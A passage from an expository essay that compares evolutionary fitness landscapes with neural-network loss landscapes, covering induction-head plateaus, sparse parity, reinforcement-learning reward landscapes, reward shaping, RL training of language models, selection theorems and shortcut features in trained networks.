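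Singh and colleagues then fixed selected parts of the computation in their finished form throughout training, which they call clamping. The sudden drop in loss normally took about 200,000 steps, but it took about 75,000 when they supplied the previous-token operation. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, and the network had to learn only to copy it, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three operations interact: recording the previous token, matching the query to that record, and copying the label to the output. The network learns each one gradually when the other two are in place, but learning all three together produces a plateau and then a sudden drop, much as the product of several small weights does.

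Clamping experiments also showed what makes the plateau longer. With more kinds of character, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying, and with more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching.

The plateau at 50 percent may be a useful stage. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a similar task with 32 labels, eight of which appeared in each example. The network first learned to guess one of these eight, which raised its accuracy from about 3 percent towards 12.5 percent, and only then formed an induction head. To remove this early gain, Reddy reduced the number of labels to eight and showed all of them in every example. Only two of six networks then formed an induction head, while the other four slowly settled into a poor solution.

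A simplified model of the task shows why. If *L* is the number of possible labels and *N* is the number in each example, the initial slope for the output layer has the size

(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

With 32 labels and eight in each example, this is 0.044. With eight labels in total, it is zero, and training starts at a saddle. From there, one path leads to an induction head and another to the poor solution. Reddy also found that the early stage does not have to involve attention, as long as the output layer learns to use the labels it receives. This gives the two attention heads something to improve.

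Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order of events mathematically for an even simpler transformer. If all the weights start at zero, training moves the network in only 19 directions, whatever its size, and three of these make up the induction head. When they allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed slightly faster, so the other 16 were not needed to build it.

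Copying to the output emerges first, then matching, and finally the previous-token head, even though that head comes first in the finished circuit. Each part can improve before the others are ready because untrained attention returns an average over all the positions it can attend to. For *N* labelled items, this average contains a small share of the correct label, so copying it to the output already helps a little. The output layer learns to do this in time proportional to *N*.

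Matching then starts to improve because of a similar accident. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so an untrained head averages over fewer tokens near the start of the sequence. The third item makes up one sixth of the average at its own label but only one eighth at the next label. This difference weakly links each label to its own item. The resulting slope is proportional to 1/*N*², where *N* is the number of items, so the learning time is proportional to *N*². Once matching works, the slope for the previous-token head is steep, and that head forms quickly.

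The theorem about timing assumes idealised inputs and lets only the three relevant parameters change, so it does not predict when a language model will form induction heads. But it shows that neither head is ever completely useless. An untrained attention head is already a very weak version of the finished part, whereas an organism may lack a gene altogether.

Some circuits may need more stages to form than others. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that the induction head forms in one phase, while a circuit for a harder kind of in-context learning forms in several.

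### A task with no credit for a partial answer

Sparse parity, a version of Valiant's parity problem, seems to offer no early gains. Each input is a string of *n* bits, written as +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of a small, unknown set of *k* of them. As before, a nearly correct set predicts the output no better than a completely wrong one. When *n* is 50 and *k* is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

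In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network can nevertheless learn this task with ordinary SGD. They tested inputs of up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. For every type of network, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at a suitable learning rate. Accuracy usually stayed near 50 percent for most of training and then rose suddenly.

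SGD does not seem to find the answer by random search. If it did, about 1 percent of runs would succeed in the first hundredth of the average time, or about 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no such early successes. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its starting weights and very little on which examples it saw.

The gradient is larger for the relevant bits from the beginning. Suppose a single rectified linear unit starts with all its weights at 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. Barak and colleagues use a simple loss that rewards agreement between the unit's output and the correct answer. With five bits, two of which matter, the slope has a size of 0.1875 for each relevant weight and 0.0625 for each irrelevant one. The slopes differ because the unit's output correlates slightly more with products of a few bits than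 with products of many, even though the unit does not compute parity. Multiplying the correct output by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a shorter product, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit makes the product longer.

This difference shrinks roughly as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples. For *n* = 100 bits, of which *k* = 4 are relevant, that is about a million. The relevant weights grow steadily throughout the plateau, but this doesn't show in the accuracy because the output depends on all of them together. For an idealised network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, with *k* at least 3, Barak and colleagues prove that nearly all the training time passes before the error falls below 49 percent.

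This is consistent with the earlier result that parity is practically unlearnable from averages, because the difference in slopes soon becomes far too small to detect if the number of relevant bits grows with *n*. Gradient descent finds these structures only when few parts have to come together at once.

### Counting the inputs that must be learned together

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a general measure, the leap complexity of a task. Any function of bits written as +1 and −1 is a sum of products of those bits, each with some coefficient. Suppose a network learns these products one after another. The task's leap is the largest number of new bits the network has to learn at once, when it learns the products in the order that makes this number smallest.

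For example, these functions depend on the same four bits:

| Function | Leap | Approximate number of steps with 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The estimates, which leave out constants and logarithmic factors, come from Abbe and colleagues' conjecture that learning takes about *d*^(leap − 1) steps for *d* bits, with a minimum of about *d*. In the first function, the single bit z₁ gives the network an immediate signal. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. In the last function, the network has to find all four bits at once.

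Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD. It needs exceptions for certain coefficients, and their proof of learning in stages covers only cases where the leaps get larger during training. In an experiment with standard SGD, though, a network learned a sum of four products in order, with a plateau before each new group of bits.

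The second row of the table resembles Lenski's experiment. Adding the product z₁z₂ to the task changes the final goal a little, but it reduces the estimated number of steps by a factor of 10,000 because finding half of the bits now lowers the loss. Rewarding simpler logic functions had the same effect on populations of programs. In both cases, a change in the environment or the data made the structure reachable, while the search method stayed the same.

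The two kinds of difficulty differ, however. EQU applied to a single pair of bits is the product of the two, which a network should learn quickly. It was hard for Lenski's programs because they had to assemble a long list of instructions that worked together. Leap complexity counts unknown inputs, but it doesn't measure how many parts a mechanism needs once those inputs have been found.

### Waiting, discarding and keeping spare parts

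A population's fitness and a network's accuracy can both stay level for a long time and then jump. A population waiting for a rare double mutant makes no progress towards it during the plateau, which is why many isolated populations produce a first success much sooner than one. A network learning sparse parity, however, makes progress throughout the plateau, so running many copies at once gives much less than a proportional speed-up, as Barak and colleagues found. Making a network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain point.

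The comparison is less clear for a population drifting on a neutral network. It may be accumulating parts that a later mutation will make useful, as some of Lenski's programs did, but selection does not favour those parts before that mutation occurs.

Networks also discard temporary structures. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, heads in the first layer contributed directly to the output early in training, perhaps by using simple associations between tokens. By the end, cutting this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The induction heads might have formed just as well without it, so this doesn't prove that it was scaffolding. Lenski and colleagues could reverse a harmful mutation to test whether a later function depended on it, and Reddy's experiment with eight labels is closer to that kind of test.

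An induction head may be temporary. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can fade if training continues long enough. Reddy did not see this in his much smaller networks, and suggests that large networks slowly memorise the training examples until they no longer need to look back at the context.

The networks that Singh and colleagues trained kept many spare parts, whereas Muller expected parts to become indispensable over time. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the others could compensate. A network with only one working head in that layer could still learn the task, but more slowly, so the spare heads sped up training but weren't necessary.

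The difference probably comes from mutation, which tends to disable spare genes. That is how the two proteins in the fungal pump came to need each other. Gradient descent does not tend to break parts that already work, so a network can keep several copies of a circuit without any of them becoming essential.

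## Reinforcement learning, where valleys and plateaus return

The networks discussed so far mostly learned from examples with known correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number for how well it did, but no information about which actions would have been better. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the average total reward

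J(θ) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. J is a landscape on which training moves up, as evolution tends to on a fitness landscape.

The agent also gathers its own data, so if it never opens a certain door, it gets no information about what lies behind it. A classifier, by contrast, is given pictures of cats however badly it recognises them. Policy gradient methods estimate the slope of J from the agent's own attempts. They raise the probability of actions that led to above-average reward and lower the probability of the others.

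### A good action that the agent rarely tries

Take a single choice among a few actions. Most policies use the softmax function, which gives action *a* the probability p(a) = e^(θ_a) / Σ e^(θ_b), where the sum runs over all the actions. The slope of J for the parameter θ_a is then

p(a) × (r(a) − J)

The second factor is how the action's reward compares with the average. The first factor makes the slope tiny for any action the policy rarely chooses, however good that action is.

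Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001. The expected reward J is 0.5998, so the slope for the best action is 0.001 × 0.4002, or about 0.0004. The policy is on a plateau, though no valley blocks the way up. Even with exact gradients, the best action needs about 1,900 time units (learning rate times number of steps) to reach a probability of one half, compared with about 3 if all three actions start out equally likely. If the two rare actions start at one in a million, it needs about 1.9 million. With the original probabilities, an agent that has to estimate the gradient tries the best action only once in 1,000 attempts on average, so it may not notice it.

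Natural selection would be faster here. If the three probabilities were the shares of three asexual types in a very large population, with the rewards as their growth rates, the best type would catch up with the second best in about 17 time units. The softmax gradient is slower because a rare action's parameter has a small slope, and the action's probability also responds weakly to changes in that parameter. A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the first effect. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that this variant multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on how much better than average the action is. Selection changes the shares of competing types in the same way.

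### Five right actions in a row

The plateau is much flatter if a reward depends on several right actions. Suppose a task pays 1 for five right choices in a row and nothing otherwise, and the agent starts with a 0.1 chance of making each one. It succeeds on average once in 100,000 tries, and the slope for each right action is 0.1^5 × 0.9, or 0.000009. If each update uses 1,000 tries, about 99 updates in 100 include no success and so give the agent no direction in which to change.

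A population faces the same problem when five mutations are beneficial only if all are present, because having four of them is no better than having none. For the agent, though, a success raises the probability of each of the five actions, and doubling each from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the next success 32 times as likely. In an asexual population, selection can spread a lineage that has all five mutations, but it does not make those mutations more likely to occur in other lineages.

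Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for a chain of states with four actions in each, only one of which leads towards the reward. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the slope shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of about 600 states, it is below 10^-71. This is the exact gradient, so more data would not make it steeper. However, algorithms designed to explore rarely visited states can solve the chain in a number of tries that grows only polynomially with its length.

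### No bad peaks, but very long climbs

In theory, simple policies have a good landscape. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent converges to the best policy when policies are "tabular", meaning that they have separate parameters for every state. The proof assumes exact gradients, small steps and training that sometimes starts in each state. The last assumption removes much of the difficulty of exploration, since the agent doesn't have to find its own way to distant states.

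*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves that the tabular policies above any level of reward form a connected set, as long as every policy keeps visiting all the states. The path between two policies mixes them in each state, weighting each policy by how often it visits that state.

Suppose an agent turns left or right at two successive forks and earns a reward of 1 if the two turns match. "Always left" and "always right" are both optimal, but averaging their probabilities gives an agent that turns at random and earns 0.5 on average. With Zeng and colleagues' weighting, the agent follows "always left" after a left turn and "always right" after a right turn, so it always earns 1. Their construction also makes the reward change at a constant rate along the path, so it rises all the way from a poor policy to the best one.

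The agent in this example has to remember which way it turned first. If it can't, the two choices interact like mutations with reciprocal sign epistasis, and a valley separates the two solutions. Zeng and colleagues cite a standard control problem in which hiding part of the state disconnects the good solutions, but they leave the general case open. Their theorem also covers neural networks, but only if the first layer has at least twice as many units as the task has states, which they acknowledge is impractical for large tasks.

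A landscape without bad peaks can still take extremely long to climb. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct tasks with at most three actions per state where the climb is this slow even with exact gradients and an evenly spread start. In some states, the best action is worth taking only once the agent behaves well in later ones, which is sign epistasis between choices in different states. Until then, the gradient makes that action less likely, so its probability is very low by the time it becomes useful.

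The delays also compound. The time each key state takes is at least roughly the time taken by the key state two places earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first takes 1,000 updates, the third takes at least about 30,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

These delays come from the search method at least as much as from the landscape. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of updates the natural policy gradient needs does not depend on the number of states. It needs at most 20,000 updates to come within 1 percent of the maximum conceivable reward when gradients are exact and γ is 0.99.

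### Cliffs and rough ground

Neural network policies share parameters among states, so the tabular theorems do not apply to most practical agents. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) mapped the average reward around trained policies in 27 standard tasks by changing the parameters in two random directions. The reward surfaces had broad peaks in easy tasks but were mostly flat or very noisy in video games with rare rewards. In the game Private Eye, a large region of zero reward separated the agent from a distant, much higher peak.

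In almost every task, the surface sometimes had cliffs in the direction of the gradient, where the reward held steady or rose briefly before dropping sharply. Sullivan and colleagues compared two training methods at 12 policies near cliffs and 12 others. With one setting, a few updates of the older method, A2C, lowered the reward by 7.0 percent near cliffs and raised it by 4.4 percent elsewhere. PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, lowered it by 0.2 percent near cliffs and 0.1 percent elsewhere. They take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. But PPO hardly changed the reward anywhere in these tests, so it may have avoided the cliffs only because it barely changed the policy.

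The surface can also be rough at every scale. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) consider tasks in which almost identical policies soon produce very different movements. If the difference grows faster than discounting reduces its importance, the landscape can become fractal, with no slope to follow. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, growth of just over 1 percent per step meets this condition.

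For a single pendulum, they found a nearly smooth surface. For an acrobot, which has two linked arms, their estimate implies that shrinking a parameter change by a factor of 1,000 shrinks its effect by a factor of only about 20. The theorem limits how rough such a landscape can be but doesn't show that every chaotic task reaches the limit. It also concerns tasks without a fixed end. If a task has a fixed length and smooth physics, the surface is smooth, although it may be too steep and uneven for practical step sizes.

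Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single update can change a policy's reward. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged walker and tried 1,000 alternative updates from each. For many policies, some of these updates cut the reward by more than half, and for the worst policies about one in ten did. They also studied other simulated walkers and found that the failing policies usually moved normally until a sudden misstep. Two policies with similar average reward could differ greatly in their risk of a large drop after an update, and rejecting updates that increased this risk lowered it within 40 steps.

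Rahn and colleagues also measured the reward along straight lines between policies. They usually found deep valleys between policies from separate training runs but almost none between policies from the same run, even those hundreds of thousands of updates apart. Similarly, straight low-loss paths connect image classifiers that share their early training. Rahn and colleagues tested only straight lines, so a curved path may still avoid the valleys between runs.

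Some surfaces look much gentler. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares two ways of making simulated bodies walk. It reports far fewer separate peaks when training adjusts a policy than when a planner chooses every joint force directly.

### Smoothing the surface with random actions

When an agent's actions are partly random, its expected reward is an average over nearby actions, which smooths the landscape. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that training could be difficult even with exact gradients, and that adding randomness helped in some tasks by smoothing the landscape.

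Later work shows the drawback of smoothing more clearly. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that as the variance of random actions increases, the average reward over them spreads out as heat does over time. For a fixed state and fixed values of the actions, a policy with some randomness is never at a strict peak, because some change to its average action or amount of randomness will always leave it at least as good. The amount of randomness therefore works rather like an added dimension that turns a peak into a saddle. But improving the policy often means reducing the randomness, which makes the surface rough again.

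Too much randomness can erase the best solution. If a bell-shaped peak is ten times narrower than the spread of the random actions, averaging over them reduces its height to about a tenth in one dimension and about a ten-thousandth in four. Wang and colleagues attribute policy gradients' trouble with quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, to such narrow peaks.

### Deceptive rewards

A reward is deceptive if improving it leads away from the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to find their way through a maze and scored them by how close to the exit they finished. A dead end near the exit is a local peak, because a robot has to move away from the exit to get out of it. In the harder of two mazes, evolution with this score succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs.

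Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the distance and favoured robots that finished somewhere unlike the places earlier robots had reached. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Novelty search can keep moving without any improvement, as drift on a neutral network can, but unlike drift it records where it has been and avoids going back. It lost most of its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, because robots could then be novel just by wandering into empty space.

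Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In the five-action task, an agent that could save its progress after each right action would need about ten tries per action instead of 100,000 for the whole sequence. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. It returned to stored situations by restoring saved games, which a physical robot cannot do, but a later version learned to travel back to them.

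Go-Explore resembles a divided population because it stores unfinished attempts, so the current best one doesn't displace them. Quality-diversity search is closer still to Wright's idea. A widely used version, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. A modified copy of one solution can replace the best solution for another kind of behaviour if it performs better. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a collection of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. After the researchers damaged a leg, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked. But someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and a poor choice can leave out useful intermediate solutions.

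### Extra rewards and easier starts

Shaped rewards work more like scaffolding. They pay for progress before the agent reaches the goal, so the designer has to know roughly what progress looks like. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. The next year, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this by adding

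γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to each reward, where Φ is the designer's estimate of how promising a state is. The agent then loses on the way out what it gains on the way back, and the best policy stays the same.

*SLOPE* (2026) applies shaping to agents that learn to predict rewards and plan with those predictions. An existing method predicted an almost flat reward surface over states with zero true reward. Its predictions were accurate but gave the planner no direction to follow. SLOPE's deliberately optimistic predictions varied more and gave clearer guidance.

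A curriculum acts as scaffolding by making the task easier at first. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen recorded one human game of Montezuma's Revenge and trained an agent to finish it from a point near the end. They then moved the starting point back in stages, so the agent had to learn only a few new actions each time before reaching a part it could already play. It eventually scored 74,500 points from the beginning of the game and no longer needed the easier starts.

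The easy stage does not always have to come first. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) starts with rare rewards and adds frequent ones later, and finds that this switch can smooth the policy's loss landscape, for example in a simulated Moon landing.

### How pretraining helps language models off the plateau

Developers now commonly train language models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, even if the reasoning was nearly correct.

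The most common algorithm generates several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If all of them fail, the comparison provides no signal. If each of 16 answers has a 1 percent chance of success, all of them fail 85 percent of the time, but at a 30 percent chance, all of them fail only about 0.3 percent of the time.

Pretraining on text gives models a reasonable chance of success from the start. If a solution needs 1,000 right choices and the model makes each one with probability 0.99, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.999, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. Real tasks are less strict, because many wordings work and a model can correct some of its mistakes, but small improvements from pretraining can still move a task from a plateau to a usable slope. Random changes to weights also help large pretrained models far more than untrained ones.

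In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a pretrained model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent without worked solutions to imitate. The model could already solve some of the problems, so it had successes to learn from. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

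### New solutions or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or makes models use existing ones more reliably. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which models without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. It also cites evidence that pretrained models already check their work and go back to correct mistakes.

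Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 95 percent of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate has risen from 16 to 47.5 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

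Training can lose solutions in this way because it tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. One reason is that when two correct answers earn the same reward, the softmax slope is larger for the more common one. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 and all other answers are wrong, their slopes are 0.18 and 0.06, so the more common answer moves further ahead. Selection between two equally fit types would leave their ratio unchanged, apart from drift. Rewarding variety can counteract the loss of variety, but it also keeps some probability on worse answers.

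Other studies from 2025 support the view that training can produce new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model simple operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. The model could then handle longer combinations it had not practised.

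Success after many attempts is also an imperfect test of ability. Answers in the competition DeepSeek used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. A pretrained model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. If every solution it could ever produce counted as an existing ability, training could never teach it anything new.

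*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares several explanations by altering the original version of one trained model as it works on hard competition problems. The paper traces the improvement to a few decisions that the original model would not make. This partly reconciles the two sides, because making a few correct choices more likely can put a solution within practical reach for the first time. If a solution depends on five decisions and the original model gets each right 10 percent of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Raising each chance to 90 percent raises the success rate to 59 percent.

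## What each landscape implies about the structures that can be reached

Sometimes we can predict what a successful thing will be like from what success requires. If traders who bet in a certain way end up with nearly all the money, we know how rich traders bet without following anyone's career. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed looking for more results of this kind. A selection theorem has the form "whatever is selected for X will have structure Y", where the selection could come from evolution, training or a market.

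### What scores best and what a search can reach

The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, leads to one such theorem. Suppose traders repeatedly stake a fraction *f* of their money at even odds and win 60 percent of the time. In the long run, the logarithm of a trader's money grows per bet by

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest when *f* is 0.2, which gives growth of about 2 percent per bet. Traders who always stake half their money lose about 3 percent per bet. If both types are present, those who stake a fifth will eventually hold almost everything.

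But suppose every trader starts out staking 5 percent, which gives growth of 0.9 percent, and new traders copy old ones, occasionally changing one or both of two rules. Changing only the first rule raises the stake to 50 percent, changing only the second lowers it to zero, and changing both raises it to 20 percent. Either change alone does harm, so the traders are on a low peak and go on staking 5 percent, even though the theorem is still true.

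*Understanding Selection Theorems* describes selection theorems as results about what the optima look like in a class of environments. For such a result to apply to a system, the system must also reach an optimum. Srivastava and colleagues define the reachability of a genotype as the probability that an adaptive walk from a given starting point arrives at it, and this probability can be close to zero even for the fittest genotype.

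Different internal structures may also satisfy the same theorem about behaviour. One trader could decide to stake a fifth of her wealth by solving the equation and another by following a rule of thumb, and they would grow equally rich.

### Are evolved structures accidents of the route?

Measured landscapes only partly support the idea, suggested by Wright's picture, that evolution gets trapped on the nearest peak and that the structures of organisms are therefore accidents of the route their ancestors took. On the rugged DHFR landscape, most adaptive walks ended on high peaks, though not on the same ones. The route had more influence on which high peak a population reached than on whether it reached one.

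Eyes show the same mixture. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses light on a retina. A selection theorem about eyes might have predicted that much from optics. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes the blind spot. In octopuses the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. This difference is probably due to evolutionary history, since optics doesn't explain it.

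### Does low loss determine what a network has learned?

The task and the loss alone do not determine a network's structure, even when training always reaches zero loss. The argument that they do assumes that networks do not get trapped, but training can miss good solutions, as it does on tasks with high leap complexity.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two signals, the animal's shape *s* and the background *g*. Both are 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and in the training pictures they always agree. If the output is *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*g*, the squared error is

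Loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Every setting with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 has zero loss. At (1, 0) the network uses only shape, and at (0, 1) it uses only background. A straight path of zero loss joins these two settings, yet they give opposite answers for a cow standing on sand.

The setting that training reaches depends on the search. If the background signal is twice as strong, the condition becomes *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero changes *w*₂ twice as fast as *w*₁ and stops at *w*₁ = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 0.4. The background then supplies 80 percent of the output, although shape alone would have been enough.

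In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) gave image classifiers a similar choice. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on the ordinary pictures ignored it. They compared what the networks used by moving the box at random, removing it, or replacing the photograph behind it.

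Curved paths of low loss were easy to find between networks that relied on different cues. Straight paths between them had barriers, even after the units of one network were reordered. So a single connected low-loss region can contain networks that work in quite different ways, and somewhere along the path the network has to switch from one cue to the other.

Further training didn't always cause that switch. In one test, 60 percent of the original training pictures had boxes, and Lubana and colleagues then continued training on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a small learning rate, the network classified 75.8 percent of box-free pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 17.5 percent when the box was in a random position. When the photograph was random and the box marked a class, the network chose that class 90.1 percent of the time.

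Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the loss, one favouring a barrier on the straight line to the old network and the other favouring similar internal activity with and without boxes. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73.4 percent, and the network followed the box on random photographs 8.75 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that such differences can arise without any change to the data. They compared copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, that had the same pretraining and the same further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

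The copies did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but fell into two clusters. Straight paths within a cluster had little or no barrier, but paths between clusters often had a large one. Models in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order. They would classify "the dog scared the cat" as implying "the cat scared the dog", because the words are the same. Models in the larger cluster used grammar, though they also used other shortcuts.

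Juneja and colleagues also followed models during training on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning. Some models near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly settled there. They conclude that the clusters trap training. However, they tested only straight paths, so a curved path might still connect the clusters, though entropic confinement could keep a network from following such a path.

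Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons, the networks must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified case, and it's hard to test because a search may miss the right reordering. Ordinary-width ResNets trained in the same way still have barriers between them after reordering, and nobody has shown that they all use different features. Networks that do rely on different features can sometimes be joined by a straight low-loss path, as the cow example shows, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for linear models.

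### Selection by abundance

If several structures work equally well, a search tends to find the most common one. This can happen even when a rarer structure is better, as in the earlier simulation of 12-letter RNA. In 2014 Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis called this effect in evolution the "arrival of the frequent", since selection can't favour a form that hasn't appeared yet.

Suppose a population of 10,000 can evolve a common form with a 5 percent advantage or a rare form with a 10 percent advantage. Mutation produces the common form once in 100,000 births and the rare one once in 100 million. Only about one in ten mutants of the common form escapes early loss, so a successful one arises about every 100 generations. A successful mutant of the rare form arises about every 50,000 generations. The common form therefore comes first about 499 times in 500, and if it is a peak, the population stays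 there. In a population of 100 million, the rare form would succeed within about five generations, long before the common one could take over, and would usually win because it is fitter.

Common forms also tend to be simple. If a form requires particular letters at 10 sites of a gene, about one sequence in a million has them, compared with about one in a trillion if it requires 20. In 2022 Iain Johnston and colleagues reported that simple, symmetrical shapes are much more common among protein complexes and RNA folds than they would be if every possible shape were equally likely. They found the same bias in simulations that gave no advantage to symmetry. They propose that a simple shape needs only a short set of instructions, which random mutations are more likely to produce than a long one. The theory sets only an upper limit on how common a complex form can be, so some simple forms may be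 rare too.

A structure can be predictable without being the fittest, if most evolutionary routes lead to it. This is another argument against the claim that evolved structures depend on which route evolution happened to take.

In neural networks, the counterpart of the number of genotypes is the volume of parameter space in which a network computes a given function. Small differences in how far the weights can vary without changing the function have large effects on this volume. If each of 100 independent combinations of weights can vary over a range 20 percent wider in one solution than in another, the first solution fills about 80 million times the volume.

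In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis repeatedly set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs each network computed. Simple functions kept recurring. There are 2^128 possible functions, so if all were equally likely, even billions of trials would almost never produce the same one twice. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that the functions SGD finds most often are largely those that random weights produce most often among networks that fit the training data.

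Researchers disagree about how much SGD adds to this. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues kept trying random weights until a network fitted a small training set. These networks did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that volume explains most of the effect. But in 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that widening a network improved its performance on new data only when they trained it with SGD, not when they sampled weights at random. SGD therefore seems to add its own bias, at least for the small training sets on which random sampling is practical.

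The two explanations are hard to separate because they often make the same prediction. In the cow example with the stronger background, gradient descent from zero ends at weights of 0.2 and 0.4. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep only the pairs that give zero loss, the weights in those pairs also average 0.2 and 0.4.

Neither a large volume nor a preference for simple functions guarantees a good solution. For example, a network trained to recognize horses may rely on a box in the corner of the photographs, because the box is a simpler cue than a horse's shape. Yunis reports overcoming such misleading cues in simple settings by training networks to learn more varied features.

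### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved and trained networks that produced the same output. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the ones a visitor chose became the parents of the next 15. Visitors could continue from one another's pictures, and nobody set an overall target.

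One of these networks produced a picture of a skull, and Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a standard layered network that performed the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The new picture was practically identical to the old one.

Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and the whole network used only 24 distinct patterns. Changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, the hidden units had irregular patterns, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any single weight distorted the output image.

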